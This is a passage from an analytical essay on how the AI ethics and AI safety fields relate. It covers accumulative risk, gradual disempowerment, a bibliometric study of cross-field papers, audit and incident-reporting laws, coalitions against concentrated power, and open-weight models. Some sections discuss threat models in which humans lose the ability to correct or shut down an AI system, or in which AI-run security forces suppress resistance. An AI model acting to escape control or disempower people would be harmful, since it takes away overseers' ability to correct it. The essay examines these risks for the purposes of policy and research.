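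Vredenburgh's other point is that what the precautionary principle rules out depends on how many decisions are considered at once. The principle is, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If each of 1,000 AI deployments carried an independent 0.01% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%, but a regulator who judged the deployments one at a time might approve them all. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) contains a formal version of this point, in which total risk rises with the number of AI actions, provided that their average chance of contributing to an irreversible loss stays above some minimum. Risk can accumulate this way without any loss of resilience, because the thousandth deployment is no more dangerous than the first. Vredenburgh notes that decisive risks can accumulate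 this way too.

In their *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say their model can accommodate accumulative risk because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over several centuries, they would not count that as a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent but makes it less useful, since nobody could tell from AI's capabilities alone whether humanity had reached a plateau.

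They also argue that an ideal decision-maker would apply the precautionary principle correctly, taking into account that each year of development makes AI harder to remove and imposing a ban once the total risk crossed the permitted level. But they agree with Vredenburgh about the politics, and admit that it is hard in practice to tell when the risk has done so. Her worry therefore still applies to actual regulators.

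### Other routes from ordinary AI to catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already tried to connect the two fields with a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They argue that AI could be what Toby Ord calls a "risk factor", something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond, even if it doesn't cause the catastrophe itself. For example, recommendation algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could make a pandemic deadlier, and an AI arms race could raise the chance of nuclear war. Their diagram links present AI to nuclear, biological and climate risks, and also to unaligned AI, since competing developers may neglect safety.

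Because dangers such as nuclear war already exist, this argument requires less proof than Kasirzadeh's, but neither argument includes probabilities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say that AI could help prevent some catastrophes and that they haven't tried to estimate its net effect.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a trigger or a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need human labour and thought. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, companies would depend less on workers, and governments could tax AI profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens because they don't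 rely on taxing them.

Each change could also reinforce the others. Companies might use their profits to lobby against limits on automation, and people who lived on state payments would have less leverage over the state. Output could keep growing while people lost influence over what it was for. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

This account explains better than Kasirzadeh's why the change would be permanent. People could not reverse it because they would have lost the means to do so, including strikes, meaningful votes and the threat of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues also address resistance, suggesting that AI-run security forces could stop an uprising before it began, though Jedlička finds their treatment of resistance too brief.

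A network that monitored only for falling resilience might miss such a change, since the economy and the state could remain stable. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. But people who doubt that very capable AI is coming are less likely to accept their argument, because it depends on machines outcompeting people at almost everything.

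### Attempts to model accumulation

Kasirzadeh called for simulations, and researchers have since begun to model parts of the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from capable AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. The paper identifies places to intervene and notes that preventing the first step would be difficult because people want capable AI. A flowchart like this doesn't show how likely each step is or how quickly it would happen.

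*WolfSociety* (2026) comes closer to a test. It simulates a financial society over 30 days, in which some agents are harmful and their influence builds through repeated interactions. The society collapses when harmful influence has spread widely and either prices are severely distorted or cash runs short. The simulation can estimate the share of harmful agents at which the chance of collapse reaches 50%. Its thresholds apply only inside the simulator, though, and 30 days is too short to show whether a society could rebuild.

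Some researchers have kept the idea of accumulation without the claim about extinction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls harms "accumulative" when they develop through everyday use of AI, and argues that they deserve sustained attention, as existential risks do. The paper states that its scenario is an illustration, not evidence that such harms occur in every system.

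*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is mainly about irreversibility. It models how people's skills change as they come to depend on AI. The model predicts that above a critical level of AI capability, people would suddenly lose skills, and that taking the AI away would not be enough to restore them. Existing evidence supports the model's assumed rates of decay for unused skills, but not the critical level or the sudden loss. Testing those predictions would require long-term studies of people whose work depends on AI, including how their skills change when they have to work without it.

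## Shared agendas on accountability and concentrated power

Researchers in the two fields could also cooperate if they want some of the same things, such as an outside check on AI companies. They would not need to widen the meaning of "safety" or agree that present harms may end in catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such cooperation in their set of 3,555 papers. They distinguish four ways researchers in one field treat the other.

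In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts, but it easily turns into personal attacks. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the substance of the dispute, which avoids arguments about values but leaves misconceptions in place. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and committees but divide up the work, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment, without asking how the parts affect each other. In critical bridging, they disagree openly but still build something together, such as a definition of a problem or a set of tests that both fields would accept.

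About half the papers come from the two main AI ethics conferences. The rest are safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The full text of 19 papers was unavailable, which left 3,536.

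| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 (1.7%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 (0.9%) |

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some of these papers argue that fears of losing control of AI depend on it having abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers and two thirds of the coexisting ones.

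The two fields overlap most often on the question of whose values AI should serve. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. In the bridging papers, researchers apply safety techniques, such as training a model on human preferences, to the ethical question of whose preferences to use. Researchers in the confrontational papers doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target. No bridging paper deals with robustness, a system's ability to withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, although about 20% of disengaged papers do.

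### How much the scores prove

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "deliberate refusal", but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it doesn't mention the other field. Someone who writes about protecting an image classifier from tampering may have no reason to mention AI ethics. The 95.4% is therefore the share of papers that contain little discussion of the other field, for whatever reason.

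Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's analysis probably understates how much work AI ethics and AI safety share. They instructed the model that a shared topic doesn't count as engagement, so an ethics paper that improves a safety technique is "disengaged" unless it also discusses safety as a field. Yet they recommend bridging problems, which people in the two fields can work on without writing about each other. They also told the model that linking a lack of robustness to discrimination is not enough for a high integration score. This excludes some of the work where robustness would most naturally appear, so its absence from the bridging papers is less surprising.

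The check on the model's scores was limited too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, plus 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. Their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their scores if persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the earlier figures are the better test because the model's reasons had not yet influenced their scores.

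A sample of 100 is also small for a group of more than 3,000. Even if the model had scored all 100 correctly, up to about 3% of the disengaged papers, or around 100, could belong in another mode. That is more than the 59 found to be bridging. The study is good evidence that most researchers write little about the other field, but weak evidence of exactly how many build bridges to it.

### The accountability agenda

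Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to find common themes in the 163 papers outside disengagement. The most common theme, which appears in about three quarters of the papers from each field, is that claims about safety need better evidence. Together with the papers on oversight, it suggests an agenda with four parts:

1. **Valid evaluations.** Tests should measure what developers claim they measure. Eriksson and colleagues, on the ethics side, found that many benchmarks don't clearly define this. Levinstein and Herrmann, on the safety side, found that a tool for detecting whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be detecting the word "not".
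2. **Independent audits.** Someone other than the developer should examine the system and check that the company follows its own rules.
3. **Incident reporting.** Companies should report serious failures, including those that tests missed.
4. **Enforceable public oversight.** A public body should have the expertise to understand these findings and the power to act on them.

Accountability measures depend on one another. An auditor with a bad test can certify a dangerous system, and incident reports achieve little if nobody clearly has the power to order changes, as in Kasirzadeh's monitoring network.

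Both fields have reasons to support all four. An audit, for example, could reveal that a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants or that a model helps people make weapons. But an auditor looking for one of these problems may miss the other, so the two fields could both support audits but disagree about what they should check. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Weidinger and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, note that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore want systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

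So far, public oversight features in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, so finding one among 15 themes is not very remarkable. Ethics researchers are still interested in oversight, but it features in 7 of their 26 confrontational papers, so some of the people best placed to work on it with safety researchers are currently using it to criticise them.

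### Laws that both sides have supported

Advocacy groups have cooperated more visibly than researchers. In May 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. More than 100 organisations opposed it in a joint letter published by the consumer-law group NCLC (2025). The signatories included the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, and Data & Society. They also included Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which have both since campaigned against existential risk.

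The signatories mentioned discrimination in housing and hiring as well as the production of biological weapons. They expected to disagree about other parts of the bill but wrote that on this provision "we are united". This comes close to critical bridging, although they shared opposition to the provision more than a programme of their own. Kak and Myers-West, the co-directors of the AI Now Institute, also opposed the moratorium, and Encode says it led five open letters against it. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as Matsui (2025) recalled in a letter opposing attempts to revive it later that year. Such a lopsided vote suggests that many senators had their own reasons for rejecting it.

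California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, created new duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could not punish whistleblowers. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the economic justice group Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and TechEquity Action supported it. The bill allied safety groups with economic justice groups, but there is less evidence that AI ethics researchers supported it.

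The alliance had to accept a weaker law. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Near misses in those categories no longer have to be reported, though they would be the most useful warnings of a catastrophe. The bill also lacked the third-party audits in SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, according to Lawfare.

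Illinois now requires the most advanced AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California is setting standards for auditors and will require them to register. But the Illinois law mainly concerns catastrophic risk, so its audits may not reveal whether a lender's software discriminates.

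A letter from 20 organisations, published by ARI (2026), asked the US Senate in September 2026 for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause. No AI ethics research institute signed, possibly in part because the letter emphasises "plausibly existential risks". At least six of the organisations had also signed the May 2025 letter, so there is a stable core of groups willing to cooperate, but it leans towards consumer protection and safety.

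A draft Senate bill had just given ethics and safety groups a reason to split. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Safety groups could have gained a government power they had long wanted while ethics groups lost state protections against discrimination. The signatories asked for both the power and the protections, with federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. They had no guarantee of getting either. Saxena (2026) reported the next day in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require audits and incident reports.

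### The argument from concentrated power

These alliances formed around particular laws. Six days before the pause letter, Deogin (2023), in *We are fighting a shared battle*, had proposed a more ambitious one, based on power concentration, meaning that control over AI, and through AI over other people, gathers in few hands. The argument has four steps:

1. Existential and non-existential harms from AI have the same root cause, which is that a few companies can make decisions affecting everyone without oversight.
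2. Curbing these companies' power would therefore reduce both kinds of harm.
3. The two camps would have more political influence together than apart.
4. They should therefore form a coalition, even if they never agree about superintelligence.

Deogin supports the first step by imagining two worlds. In one, AI only imitates human text, and companies use the promise of superintelligence to excuse the harm their products do. In the other, superintelligence is close, and the same companies are risking everyone's lives. People who disagree about which world they live in can still oppose these companies.

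Each side would also gain from the other. Deogin credits ethics researchers with a better understanding of corporate power and more success in countering hype, and safety researchers with a sense of urgency and with techniques that have made models behave more ethically. The coalition would use competition law, liability, lawsuits and limits on computing power to slow or stop development of more powerful systems. Deogin cites the precedent of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), which much smaller coalitions have held back for at least a decade.

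The first step is too strong. Deogin is right that AI companies could prevent a great deal of harm by stopping their work, but it doesn't follow that concentrated power causes the harm. A thousand small firms could also sell biased hiring software. Governments cause harm with AI too, and breaking up OpenAI would not stop a welfare office from wrongly cutting people's benefits.

Aiming to slow or stop development would also divide the coalition. Someone who thinks AI does real but limited harm, and expects large benefits from it, has good reason to support audits but little reason to support a halt. Deogin's argument is most persuasive to people who already believe the present course is too dangerous, whereas a coalition for accountability could be much broader.

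In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a federal plan for independent safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A coalition that defines itself by opposition to AI companies would have to decide whether to accept such support. The plan's details matter more than the endorsement, especially who writes the standards, who chooses the auditors and what happens when a company fails a review.

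### Open-weight models

"Curbing" power can mean restricting what anyone may build or giving more people access to the technology. These aims conflict over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model.

Letting people download AI models limits the developers' control. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back downloaded copies. A hospital, a university or a small country can keep using its copy without the company's permission. But users can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help people build weapons.

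Researchers in the two fields tend to notice different parts of this problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers study open-weight models mainly as a source of misuse, while some bridging papers also cover who controls AI and who can afford it. Deogin leans towards restriction, warning against enthusiasts who want to release every capability with little concern for the harm. But if governments banned the release of powerful models, the companies that already had them would gain power.

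One reply is that openness comes in degrees. Whittlestone and Ovadya, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, argue that the risks depend on what developers release, when and to whom. A developer could give auditors and academic researchers full access to a dangerous model while publishing the weights of less capable ones. This would help with accountability. But someone would still have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a company shouldn't decide that about its own critics.

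Another reply is that open weights spread power less than they appear to. Varshney warns that open access can be "colonial" if using it costs too much. Training a leading model also takes far more money and computing power than running one, so people who download it still depend on a few developers for the next version. Publicly owned computers or competition law might therefore do more to reduce concentration than publishing every model. These replies narrow the conflict but don't remove it, because any model capable enough to give its users real independence may also be capable enough to do serious damage.

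### Loss of control without concentrated power

Safety researchers also worry that people could lose the ability to correct or shut down an AI system. This could happen even if power were widely shared. For example, a democratically run public laboratory could lose control of a very capable system if nobody knew how to give it safe goals. Dividing the work among 50 laboratories might increase the risk, since any of them could have an accident and competition could tempt them all to neglect safety.

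Deogin's partial answer is to count power held by AI systems as concentrated power. On this definition, losing control to a machine is the most extreme concentration possible. But the wider definition weakens the practical argument, because competition law and public ownership deal with power held by companies. They don't give engineers a way to keep a machine from acquiring power of its own.

The first step would be easier to defend if it claimed only that unaccountable companies may be more likely to ignore warnings, hide accidents and release systems too early, even if they aren't the root cause of every danger. Independent audits and incident reports would then reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems without eliminating it. Safety researchers could join the coalition for this reason, but they would still have to continue their technical work.

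The weaker version also shows which remedies both sides can support. Audits make companies more accountable without increasing the number of dangerous systems. Breaking companies up reduces their political influence but could intensify competition. In the papers that discuss competition between developers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found broad agreement that it undermines safety precautions. The main disagreement was over whether developers and states could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

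### Reforming institutions and building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on restraining AI development and more on preparing society for it. They classify responses to AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. They say many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously often try to limit the use of AI and protect existing institutions from it.

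Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that institutions will largely determine how fast society changes. This view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that also transformed society. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, without dismissing AI or abandoning trials.

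Their proposal differs from Deogin's most clearly on open models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a company's model, an open one or none at all. The emphasis on resilience also fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

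Resilience is less useful against harms that don't arrive as shocks. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs an explanation and a way to appeal, which is a matter of accountability. Backup systems also wouldn't help much if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, including alignment, rather than resilience alone.

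Institutional reform could provide the missing appeals and enforcement, but it needs political support, and companies that benefit from weak oversight can lobby against it. The objections to Deogin's argument do not refute this point. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise campaigns that make preserving the status quo a goal in itself, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Ethics researchers who work with labour unions may find this criticism hard to accept, since a reform that removes an obstacle to AI may also remove a worker's protection.
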